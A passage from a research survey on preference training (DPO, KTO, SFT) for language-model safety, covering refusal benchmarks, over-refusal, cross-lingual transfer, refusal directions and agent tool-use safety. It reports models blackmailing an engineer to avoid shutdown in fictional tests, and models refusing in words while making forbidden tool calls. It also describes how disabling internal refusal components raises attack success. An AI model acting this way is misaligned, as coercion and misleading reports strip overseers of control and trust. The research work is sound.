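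Barmina and colleagues didn't train on pairs, so this is only a prediction. The Hausa study partly supports it, because adding DPO to imitation made refusals more selective. However, 94% to 95% of the refusals after DPO were of low quality. Clumsy wording could do real damage in a conversation about suicide, so a developer would need to protect the quality of the wording, for example by keeping an SFT term in the loss.

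Expert judgement can also guide this kind of training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, reports that work with more than 170 mental-health experts reduced answers that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. Like PsychoSafe's scores, this figure measures the answers and doesn't show whether people in distress were better off.

### OpenSafeIntent: one task, three intentions

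A model that gives safe completions has to adjust its help to the person's likely purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, with similar detail and difficulty, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Language models generated the prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF queries and filtered them, and four people checked them.

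The benchmark reports two safety scores for the three main versions. Mean safety is the share of all answers that are safe, and triplet safety is the share of sets in which all three answers are safe. If 80% of a model's answers are safe, triplet safety can range from 40%, when no set has more than one unsafe answer, to 80%, when the unsafe answers fill whole sets.

Across 20 models, triplet safety was consistently lower than mean safety. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe across whole sets more often. Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. Across the five wordings of a dual-use request, models gave only safe answers in 53% of cases, only unsafe answers in 21%, and a mixture in 25%.

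Uppaal and colleagues then sorted the dual-use answers by the kind of help they gave.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original request | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer | 21.6% | 52.1% |

An answer that left out the steps could still be unsafe. Explaining in general terms why one mixture of cleaners is deadlier than another can still help someone choose the deadlier one. Advice on traps answers a different, safer question. Models may give vague answers more often when a request is especially risky, so the comparison doesn't prove that rewording a task causes the whole difference. The automatic grader's harm scores for dual-use answers also differed more from human ratings than the human ratings differed from one another.

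The result suggests adding preference pairs in which help with a safer task is preferred to a vague answer on the original task. Without such pairs, a model might learn that a vague answer is enough.

Uppaal and colleagues also showed models the prompts they had answered unsafely and asked which kind of response would be appropriate. Some models often chose unrestricted help, so they hadn't recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose limited help or a refusal, although it had given unsafe details when answering the prompts. Pairs that show one task with different intentions might help models recognise the risk, much as ContraSafe-VL does with one text and two images. For a model that recognises the risk but still gives unsafe details, the rejected answer should probably start safely and become unsafe later, because DPO acts mostly on an answer's first words.

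### Telling requests apart and becoming more cautious

A higher refusal rate on harmful requests can have two causes. The model may have become better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. With H for the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F for the share of safe requests that it refuses,

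d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model is more likely to refuse in general.

The calculation helps interpret PsychoSafe's results on XSTest. The refusal rates below come from Barmina and colleagues, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates with the formulas.

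| Version of Qwen 3.5 | Refuses unsafe | Refuses safe | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| With PsychoSafe's system prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| After imitation training | 17.0% | 3.6% | 0.84 | 1.38 |

The system prompt mostly made the model more cautious. If d′ had stayed at 1.34, the change in c alone would have raised refusals of unsafe questions from 59% to about 76%, which is most of the increase to 78.5%.

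Imitation training seems to have made the model both less cautious and worse at telling the questions apart. Barmina and colleagues conclude that what it learned doesn't generalise well beyond the five topics. But the same model complied with none of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of risk. The small model that labelled the XSTest answers may instead have failed to recognise PsychoSafe's gentle refusals as refusals. Human labels for those answers could show whether this happened.

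Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, such as instructions to refuse, to answer directly or to offer safe help. All 13 were more inclined to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. After accounting for other factors, prompt type explained about 29% of the remaining variation in c, but only 8% in d′. Clearer instructions also made the models more cautious, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, but did not reliably change d′. The choice of model affected d′ far more than any prompt did.

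The study changed prompts, not model weights, so it can't show what preference tuning does. The distinction still applies to any tuned model, including SafeDPO, which had a perfect safety score on XSTest but a 12.4% over-refusal rate.

Safe completions are hard to assess with d′ because it counts only refusals. If a model replaces a bare refusal of the rat question with a warning and advice on traps, H falls and the model appears to discriminate less well, although its answer is just as safe and more useful. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore also sorted answers into six types. Prompts that asked for safe help raised the share of such answers from 2.8% to 6.8%. But in a check of 105 answers from three leading models, the automatic labels agreed with a human rater only 69% of the time, and most of the disagreements involved safe help.

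## mGPT: English pairs that reduce toxicity in other languages

Two studies from 2024 examined what training had changed inside small models that had learned to avoid toxic text, such as insults, slurs and obscenities. Refusal counts and answer ratings don't reveal these changes, because they measure only behaviour. The studies help explain why preference pairs in one language can change a model's behaviour in others.

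### Two continuations of one sentence

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-2 medium, a model of about 355 million parameters that continues text instead of answering requests. Its pairs therefore contain no queries or refusals. Each pair begins with a sentence from Wikipedia. The preferred text is GPT-2's ordinary continuation, made by taking the most probable token at each step. The rejected text is a continuation from the same model, steered towards toxic words by a classifier. Because GPT-2 wrote both, a model trained on these pairs can't learn to tell preferred from rejected text by its source, as it could with direct pairing in *More is Less*.

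The researchers made 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after about 6,000. They then gave the model 1,199 openings that tend to provoke extremely toxic text. DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

### Finding the toxic components

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. As the model reads and writes, it keeps an internal state, x, which is a long list of numbers, and every neuron adds something to it:

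neuron's contribution = f(k · x) × v

The key vector k determines what the neuron responds to, and the value vector v is what the neuron adds. The function f is large when the dot product k · x is large and close to zero when it is negative.

Lee and colleagues located the neurons that promote toxic text in four steps:

1. They trained a linear classifier on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It reads the model's internal states and was right 94% of the time. Its weights give a direction for toxicity.
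2. They picked the 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly in this direction.
3. They checked which words each vector makes more likely. Several favoured swear words or insults.
4. They subtracted some of these vectors from the internal state while the model was writing. Subtracting a single one lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors do influence the text.

DPO hardly changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original (1 means the same direction). But the toxic neurons became much less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the internal state.

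Suppose, with invented numbers, that a toxic neuron has the key vector (2, 1) and that an insulting sentence produces the state (3, 1). The dot product is 7, so the neuron is very active. If training shifts the state by (−2, −3), it becomes (1, −2) and the dot product is 0. The neuron now adds almost nothing, although its own weights have not changed.

To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues amplified the response of a handful of toxic neurons in the tuned model. Its toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its level before tuning, and its perplexity didn't get worse. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

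The experiment shows that the toxic neurons could still promote toxic text, but not that suppressing them was DPO's main effect. The study's design may also favour the suppression explanation, because the same classifier located the neurons and steered the generation of the rejected texts.

### Small changes across the whole model

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* In untuned models, they set only the toxic neurons to the activity they have after DPO. If those neurons were the main cause, toxicity should have dropped nearly as far as it does under DPO. Changing 256 neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

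Most of the effect came from small shifts spread over the whole model. Neurons that point towards toxicity became less active, and neurons that point away from it became more active. Slightly more than half of all neurons changed in a way that lowered toxicity, while the rest raised it and partly offset the reduction.

Yang and colleagues picked the neurons whose changes had lowered toxicity and copied only those changes into the untuned models. This made GPT-2 and Mistral less toxic than DPO did, and brought Llama and Gemma close to DPO's level. The result is less surprising given how they chose the neurons.

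They correct the 2024 account of where the change happens, but they too found that the value vectors were almost identical before and after training. They suggest that a change spread thinly across the model may be easy to disrupt from many places.

### English pairs and 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on the same 24,576 English pairs, then tested them in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Indonesian. Each model wrote 25 short continuations for each of about 1,000 openings per language. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Diversity is the share of the continuations' word pairs that are distinct.

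| Model | Toxic, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Diversity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8%, 3.9% | 18.7, 23.7 | 0.83, 0.81 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6%, 6.3% | 18.6, 25.4 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2%, 14.5% | 19.1, 21.6 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5%, 21.4% | 14.3, 17.0 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2%, 20.1% | 16.3, 19.9 | 0.80, 0.74 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8%, 23.2% | 15.8, 18.3 | 0.78, 0.66 |

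All six models became much less toxic. The four larger ones improved less, probably because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, under 2% of the total. BLOOM 1.7B also stayed more toxic when they trained only added weights than when they trained the full model.

Perplexity rose by between 13% and 37%, which may reflect worse writing. It may also reflect the test itself, because around 40% of the openings contain toxic words, and a continuation that abruptly changes the tone is harder to predict than one that keeps it. In one example, the trained model continued an opening full of threats against gay people with "we're going to come together", which is much better but not very likely. Diversity fell most in Aya-23 and hardly at all in BLOOM.

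Li and colleagues tested general ability only on BLOOM 7.1B. After preference tuning, its scores on three benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese all changed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

### Neurons that work in several languages

To explain the transfer, the researchers repeated the search for toxic neurons in mGPT. Using an English classifier and English openings, they found 36 neurons that pointed towards toxicity and were active when the model wrote toxic text.

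Many of these neurons work in several languages. One neuron's value vector, for example, promotes words about propaganda and corruption in English, Russian and German. The neurons also responded to toxic openings in many of the 17 languages, and after English DPO they responded less in all of them. When the researchers manually suppressed these 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons, average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

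Suppressing the neurons shows that they can control toxicity in many languages, but as in the GPT-2 study, this doesn't show how much of DPO's effect comes from them. Nobody has measured that share in mGPT, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest it could be small. The 36 neurons are also a mixed set, since more than a third had no toxic theme that Li and colleagues could identify. A broader version of their explanation seems safer, namely that English training changes internal states that several languages share, whichever neurons account for most of the effect.

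This version also explains a useful prediction. One can try to match translations of 200 toxic sentences to their English originals using only the model's internal states. If the matching succeeds, the model represents the two languages in similar ways.

In the invented example, suppose a Spanish translation of the insult produces the state (2.8, 1.2), close to the English (3, 1). The toxic neuron's dot product is 6.8, so it responds to the Spanish sentence too, and the shift of (−2, −3) lowers the product to −0.2. If the same insult in Hindi produces the state (−1, 2), the dot product is 0 even before the shift. Any toxic continuation in Hindi must then come from other neurons, which English training may not have affected.

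In mGPT, toxicity fell more in languages with better matching, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlations for BLOOM and Llama 2 were between 0.59 and 0.78, so matching accuracy accounts for roughly a third to three fifths of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's training data. The amount of training text could therefore explain both the matching and the transfer.

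Li and colleagues left out languages with little data because the automatic toxicity scorer doesn't support them. Their explanation of the transfer predicts that it would be weakest in these languages. They also didn't analyse insults specific to one culture, which may have no close English equivalent for the pairs to act on. Most of the work on neurons used only mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

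### From toxic words to refusals

Earlier studies had found little transfer between languages when developers trained models to refuse malicious instructions. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with DPO in 12 European languages. They started with two Llama 3.1 models that other developers had altered to rarely refuse. In every pair, a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer. One run used 2,889 English pairs, and another used the same number in each language, for a total of 34,668. The table shows attack success rates on requests in the same categories of harm.

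| Model | Languages tested | Before DPO | English pairs | Pairs in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Six with more data | 59.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| | Six with less data | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 70B | Six with more data | 67.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| | Six with less data | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |

Training on English pairs prevented most harmful answers in every language, so refusal also transfers. But the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones after English training, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages.

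The smaller model looks like an exception, because English pairs made it safer than the full set did in the six languages with less data. But English-only training also reduced the share of answers in the user's language, by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal to a Czech request still counts as safe under the attack success rate. The 70-billion-parameter model kept answering in the right language almost every time.

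Transfer also worked better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. Training the smaller model only on Latvian pairs left it with an attack success rate of 35% in English, while training it only on English pairs gave 6.2% in Latvian, lower than the 8.1% that Latvian pairs achieved in Latvian.

General knowledge barely changed, with average scores on a multilingual version of MMLU shifting by at most about 0.3 points. But Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and a dataset in which the refusal is always preferred could easily increase it. Their models had also once been able to refuse, so DPO may have restored an existing mechanism, which is probably easier than building a new one.

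### A shared refusal mechanism that some languages rarely trigger

Research on the inside of chat models supports the idea of an existing mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusing depends largely on one direction in the internal state:

refusal direction = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

Without this direction, chat models answered harmful requests, and with an extra dose of it they refused harmless ones.

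Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed a refusal direction for each of 14 languages from translated requests. The directions were roughly parallel, and one computed from German, Chinese or Thai also controlled refusals in the other languages. Yet the models were much less safe in some languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' internal states, which often overlap for harmful and harmless requests outside English. A harmful request may therefore not trigger a refusal, even though the model is able to refuse.

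Among the 14 languages, only Yoruba had very little data. In October 2026, Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. In the table, a separation of 0 means the harmful and harmless states overlap, and higher numbers mean they form clearer groups.

| Language | Separation | Complies with harmful requests | After adding the English direction |
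|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |

Adding the English direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so the refusal mechanism is at least partly available in those languages. This doesn't show that the model recognises the harm, since adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect in any of the four languages. This makes sense if the harmful and harmless averages are nearly the same, because their difference would then be mostly noise. The results come from one model and machine translations, which Ivanova checked using her knowledge of related languages.

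Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the shared mechanism in connections between neurons. They identified pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers that work together when a model refuses, then kept the pairs that English shares with another language. Disabling these shared connections raised the success rate of attacks in languages other than English from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3 8B. Disabling random connections had almost no effect.

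In Qwen3, disabling the shared connections raised attack success more than disabling the full set that contains them, which raised it only to 82.7%. The size of the increase is therefore a poor guide to how much each connection normally contributes, but the difference from disabling random connections is large enough to show that the shared ones matter.

Toxicity training seemed to transfer more easily than refusal training, perhaps because refusal depends on recognizing harmful requests. A model can become less toxic in any language if toxic words become less likely. To refuse, it must first detect that a request is harmful and then produce the opening words of a refusal. Safety training mostly affects those opening words.

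### Refusing from caution and refusing from ignorance

A model may also decline to answer because it lacks the information. If both kinds of refusal depend on the same mechanism, training on safety pairs could change how often the model declines for this reason.

Son, Kim and colleagues studied this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026), using 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request is unanswerable, such as one for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another is unsafe, such as one for a real person's private number. The other two are close variants that a model should answer. For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the internal states on the answerable variants from those on the refused requests.

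The two resulting directions were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, measured at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has 92% to 95% of its length along the direction midway between them. This adds little, because it follows from the cosine similarities, and even two perpendicular directions would reach 71%.

A better test is whether a classifier trained on one kind of refusal works on the other. A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their safe variants was about 80% to 86% accurate on unanswerable requests. In the other direction, accuracy was only 58% to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The internal signal for safety refusals therefore seems more general.

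The two kinds differed markedly only in the last layers. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separated words about available information from words about law and privacy. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable requests, with a strong effect in Llama and a weak one in Gemma.

So refusal has a shared internal basis, somewhat like toxicity in mGPT, where the same neurons are involved across many languages. The comparison is loose, because Son and colleagues studied directions, not individual neurons, and did not test DPO or transfer between languages. They also kept only sets where all six models refused and answered as intended, which leaves out the borderline requests where over-refusal usually occurs.

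While preparing the models, the researchers trained some of them both to refuse unsafe requests and to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Models that learned the safety refusals first lost substantial general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Teaching the knowledge refusals first preserved general ability.

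## Tests on groups, requests and tools absent from the training pairs

When a model trained only on English pairs becomes less toxic in Spanish, the improvement must have transferred from English. Researchers can test other kinds of transfer the same way, by leaving one kind of case out of the training pairs and then testing the trained model on it.

Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs about household cleaners but none about pesticides. Safe answers rise from 40% to 80% for cleaners and from 40% to 70% for pesticides. The gains are 40 and 30 points, so three quarters of the improvement carried over. The final scores alone wouldn't show this, because the model might have started out safer on one subject. The developer would also need harmless questions about pesticides, to check that the model hasn't just learned to refuse anything about chemicals.

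### A demographic group left out

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) applied this design to requests for hate speech. Their benchmark has 43,961 English and Portuguese requests that target 16 minority groups. Each request combines a hateful statement, a setting (such as history or science fiction) and one of four ways of disguising what the person wants. The defence rate is the share of requests that do not produce harmful content (1 minus the attack success rate).

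Across 14 models, the defence rate within a single model varied by up to 42% depending on the group attacked. In both languages, models resisted attacks on Black people more often than average and attacks on disabled people less often.

The training experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In each pair, the rejected answer was harmful text generated by the model, and the preferred answer was a refusal from Google's Gemini. Brito and colleagues removed every request about Native Americans, ran DPO on the remaining pairs, and tested the model on about 2,000 of the removed requests. The defence rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73.

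With that many requests, chance can't explain the increase. But Native Americans were a fairly easy group to leave out, because the pairs still covered several other ethnic groups and models defended Native Americans about as well as average. Leaving out disabled people would have been a harder test, since their average defence rate in English was 8 points below the mean and they have less in common with the remaining groups.

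### A way of asking left out

In a parallel experiment, Brito and colleagues left out one of the four ways of asking. They chose the one that the Llama model was least resistant to.

| Left out of the pairs | Defence rate before | Defence rate after | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | 0.32 | 0.73 | 60% |
| One way of asking | 0.06 | 0.39 | 35% |

The new way of asking was probably harder because it changes more of the request. A request about Native Americans uses the same disguises as the training requests and differs mainly in whom it attacks. An unfamiliar disguise changes the structure of the whole request, and the model still has to find the harmful purpose in it. Models often change their answers even when a dual-use request is only paraphrased, so a new structure could easily cause mistakes. The benchmark results fit this explanation, since average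 defence rates ranged from about 7% to 39% across the four ways of asking but hardly varied across the 21 settings.

Measured by the odds of a safe outcome (safe answers divided by harmful ones), training had a larger effect on the new way of asking than on the new group. The odds rose tenfold for the way of asking, from 0.064 to 0.64, and nearly sixfold for the group, from 0.47 to 2.7. After training, 61% of attacks using the new way of asking still succeeded because the model had resisted so few of them at first.

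The experiment shows that a model of this size can become safer on cases it never trained on. It is weaker evidence for Brito and colleagues' conclusion that small models can learn a general concept of harm, because every training pair favoured a refusal and the tests included no harmless requests. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't assess over-refusal or the effect on general ability.

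A single small model also can't show how reliable the effect is. Even before DPO, this Llama model had an unusually high overall defence rate of 36%, above that of much larger models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen at 16%. DPO may have extended an existing tendency to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), by contrast, reports that three attempts at DPO failed to stop a Brazilian Portuguese model of about the same size from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank the training pairs almost perfectly, but the answers it wrote didn't change at all.

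### A category of harm left out

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measured both helpfulness and safety. For safety, they trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs about cybercrime and tested them on queries about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

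The table shows results for OLMo 3, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. KTO is a method related to DPO that trains on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable instead of on pairs of answers.

| Training | Safe on cybercrime | Safe on violence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| DPO, cybercrime | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| KTO, cybercrime | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| SFT on a larger model's answers, violence | 99.8% | 95.6% |
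| The same SFT, then DPO, violence | 74.5% | 63.1% |

DPO on cybercrime pairs raised the model's safety score by 19.3 points on cybercrime and 9.9 on violence, so only about half of the gain carried over. With KTO, the gains were 38.6 and 28.3 points, so nearly three quarters carried over. Karouzos and colleagues compare final scores, which hide this difference. After DPO, the model scored slightly higher on violence than on cybercrime, which looks like perfect transfer only because it had started much higher on violence.

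The same problem affects one of their tests of helpfulness, in which models trained on summaries of Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29 points lower on news than on Reddit before training, and 32 points lower after SFT and DPO on Reddit data. Training raised its scores by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly all of the gain transferred, although Karouzos and colleagues describe the final gap as over-specialisation. OLMo fits that description better. Its scores rose by 49 points on Reddit and only 21 on news in a run that began with SFT on news summaries and continued with DPO on Reddit pairs.

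They also conclude that refusing cybercrime doesn't transfer to violence, because models trained by SFT on cybercrime answers scored only 39% to 42% on violence. But these models scored no more than about 46% on cybercrime itself, so they had learned little that could transfer. The labels may be part of the reason, since many of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are only the less harmful of two unsafe ones.

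The last two rows of the table suggest that the quality of the answers matters a great deal. For these rows, a larger model wrote new answers to the queries about violence. Training on these answers made OLMo almost perfectly safe on cybercrime too, although the data contained no cybercrime queries. By this measure, safety can transfer almost completely from one category to another. But this test had no harmless queries either, so over-refusal could account for some of the gain. In the summarisation test, training on a larger model's answers made the output more repetitive. About 10% of the summaries followed the same sequence of stock phrases, compared with 0.2% of human ones.

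Adding DPO after SFT undid much of the safety gain on OLMo, while adding KTO did not. Likelihood displacement is one possible cause, since SFT had just taught the model to write the preferred answers.

### Pairs made from whole sequences of actions

A model that works as an agent uses tools such as email, databases or payment systems, often over many steps. Its mistakes can do harm directly, even when the request is legitimate. In one task from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. One model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record.

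Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained models with DPO on pairs from these tasks. Each member of a pair is a whole sequence of thoughts, tool calls and results, ending in a final message to the user. Judge models scored every sequence from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. Typical scores look like this:

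| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses entirely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out missing information and offers options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

ToolEmu's original instructions for scoring helpfulness also rewarded safety, so Plaut removed those parts. In the resulting data, the two scores were almost uncorrelated.

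Each of 27 models attempted all 144 tasks, which gave 3,888 sequences. Plaut then compared sequences from the same task and kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least 2. A difference of 1 could easily come from a judge's doubt about whether a mild risk was possible or likely. On a scale from 0 to 3, the rule allows only 3 over 1, 3 over 0 and 2 over 0. In the safety pairs, the preferred sequence therefore carries at most a possible mild risk, which avoids preferred answers that are themselves dangerous.

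Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, each scored all the sequences. Plaut made three datasets from each judge's scores, one ranked by safety, one by helpfulness and one by the average of the two. Plaut then trained each model on 72 tasks and tested it on the other 72, using the judge that had not supplied its training labels to score the results.

### Helpfulness training after safety training

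Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models had already received safety training from their developers, but they still tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking what the user wanted. The table averages Plaut's scores over the four models and both judges, with β at 0.05.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
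| Safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

To measure how much safety survived, Plaut compared three of these models:

persistence = (safety then helpfulness − helpfulness only) / (safety only − helpfulness only)

Each term is a safety score. A persistence of 1 means helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than one trained only for helpfulness. Here persistence is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) ≈ 0.84, so 84% of the safety gain remained. The average was also 84% with β at 0.1.

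When models were trained in the reverse order, first for helpfulness and then for safety, they lost almost all the effect of the helpfulness training. The equivalent figure for helpfulness was 0.11 with β at 0.05 and 0.04 with β at 0.1. These models were about as unhelpful as models trained only for safety.

These results may simply reflect weak helpfulness training, rather than show that safety training lasts and helpfulness training doesn't. In the table, helpfulness training on its own left average helpfulness unchanged, and after safety training it recovered only 0.14 of the 0.74 points that had been lost. Safety may have persisted because the later training was too weak to disturb it, and there was no gain in helpfulness for safety training to erase. Plaut is sceptical of this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. A fairer test would use helpfulness training that clearly raises helpfulness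 when used alone.

### Why no method clearly gained on both

Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful. A straight line accounts for 77% of the variation in how helpfulness changed with safety. A few runs improved slightly on both, but none did so clearly, even though the training data included sequences from models such as GPT-5.1 that were both safe and helpful.

Training on the average score was meant to produce agents of this kind. Plaut suggests that it may have failed for lack of data, since the two combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while the others had more than 10,000 each. The rule that discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 2 points may have contributed more to the failure. An agent that gathers information and then acts safely has an average score of 3, while a total refusal averages 1.5 and a task completed unsafely averages 1.5 to 2.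 The rule therefore discards comparisons between the careful agent and either of the other two.

Most of the remaining comparisons are with agents that acted unsafely and also failed at the task. A model can learn from these pairs to avoid such failures, but not that checking first is better than refusing, or better than guessing the dose and succeeding. A smaller minimum gap for the combined score would restore those comparisons. The labels in the safety pairs also can't favour a careful success over a less useful refusal, because both score 3.

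### Pairs that differ at a single step

Whole sequences also differ in many ways unrelated to safety. If two agents handle the drug request, one may list the records first, write longer notes or make a formatting error. DPO spreads its changes over all of this text, even though the decision that affects safety, whether to ask for the dose or guess it, may take up a single line.

In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built narrower pairs for agents that do household tasks in a simulator. When an agent did something unsafe, they returned the simulation to the step that caused the problem. A critic model gave the agent advice, and the agent proposed a safer action. They then removed the advice, leaving an unsafe action and a safer one for the same situation. In one task, the agent has to put a peach on a dirty plate, and the safe action is to wipe the plate first.

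The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed safely. The last column covers versions of the original tasks with different objects.

| Training | Original test | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| DPO on whole sequences | 0% | 7.5% |
| SFT on safe sequences | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| Pairs that differ at one step | 28.1% | 46.9% |

DPO on whole sequences barely helped, while training on the narrower pairs worked well and the improvement carried over to new objects. Imitation did almost as well, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having a rejected action. Unlike DPO on whole sequences here, Plaut's training made agents much safer. Plaut's pairs had large score gaps and came from many models. Asking the user a question is also a simple strategy that works in many ToolEmu tasks.

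### From chat to tools

Most safety pairs come from chat, and the 2026 evidence on whether they also make agents safer is mixed. Much of that evidence concerns models whose exact training data is unknown. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena, 2026) tested six leading models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a harmful request in words while making the forbidden tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safe its tool calls were. In some cases, models acted unsafely on 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

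Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested transfer more directly. They used SFT to train seven models on written refusals of 80 harmful requests and on 80 ordinary instructions with answers. None of these examples involved a tool. They then gave the models a web-reading tool and 296 different harmful requests.

In three models, harmful calls to the tool fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Of the other four, two stopped using the tool on harmless requests, one used it less often, and one began repeating fragments of tool calls. So refusals learned in chat can transfer to tool use, but the same training can also damage a model's ability to use tools. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

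That experiment had no rejected answers, so preference training may behave differently. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) studied models that had learned from the answers of another model that was unusually willing to accept harm. In its test, a model manages an operation and must choose between its objective and avoiding harm to people. Subsequent preference training made the models avoid harm more often, whereas SFT on safety data made them avoid it less often. Neither fully removed the other model's influence.

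Anthropic's experience suggests that the content of chat data matters as well as the training method. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted mostly of chat comparisons without tools. This training had been enough for chat, but when the model acted as an agent in fictional tests, it sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

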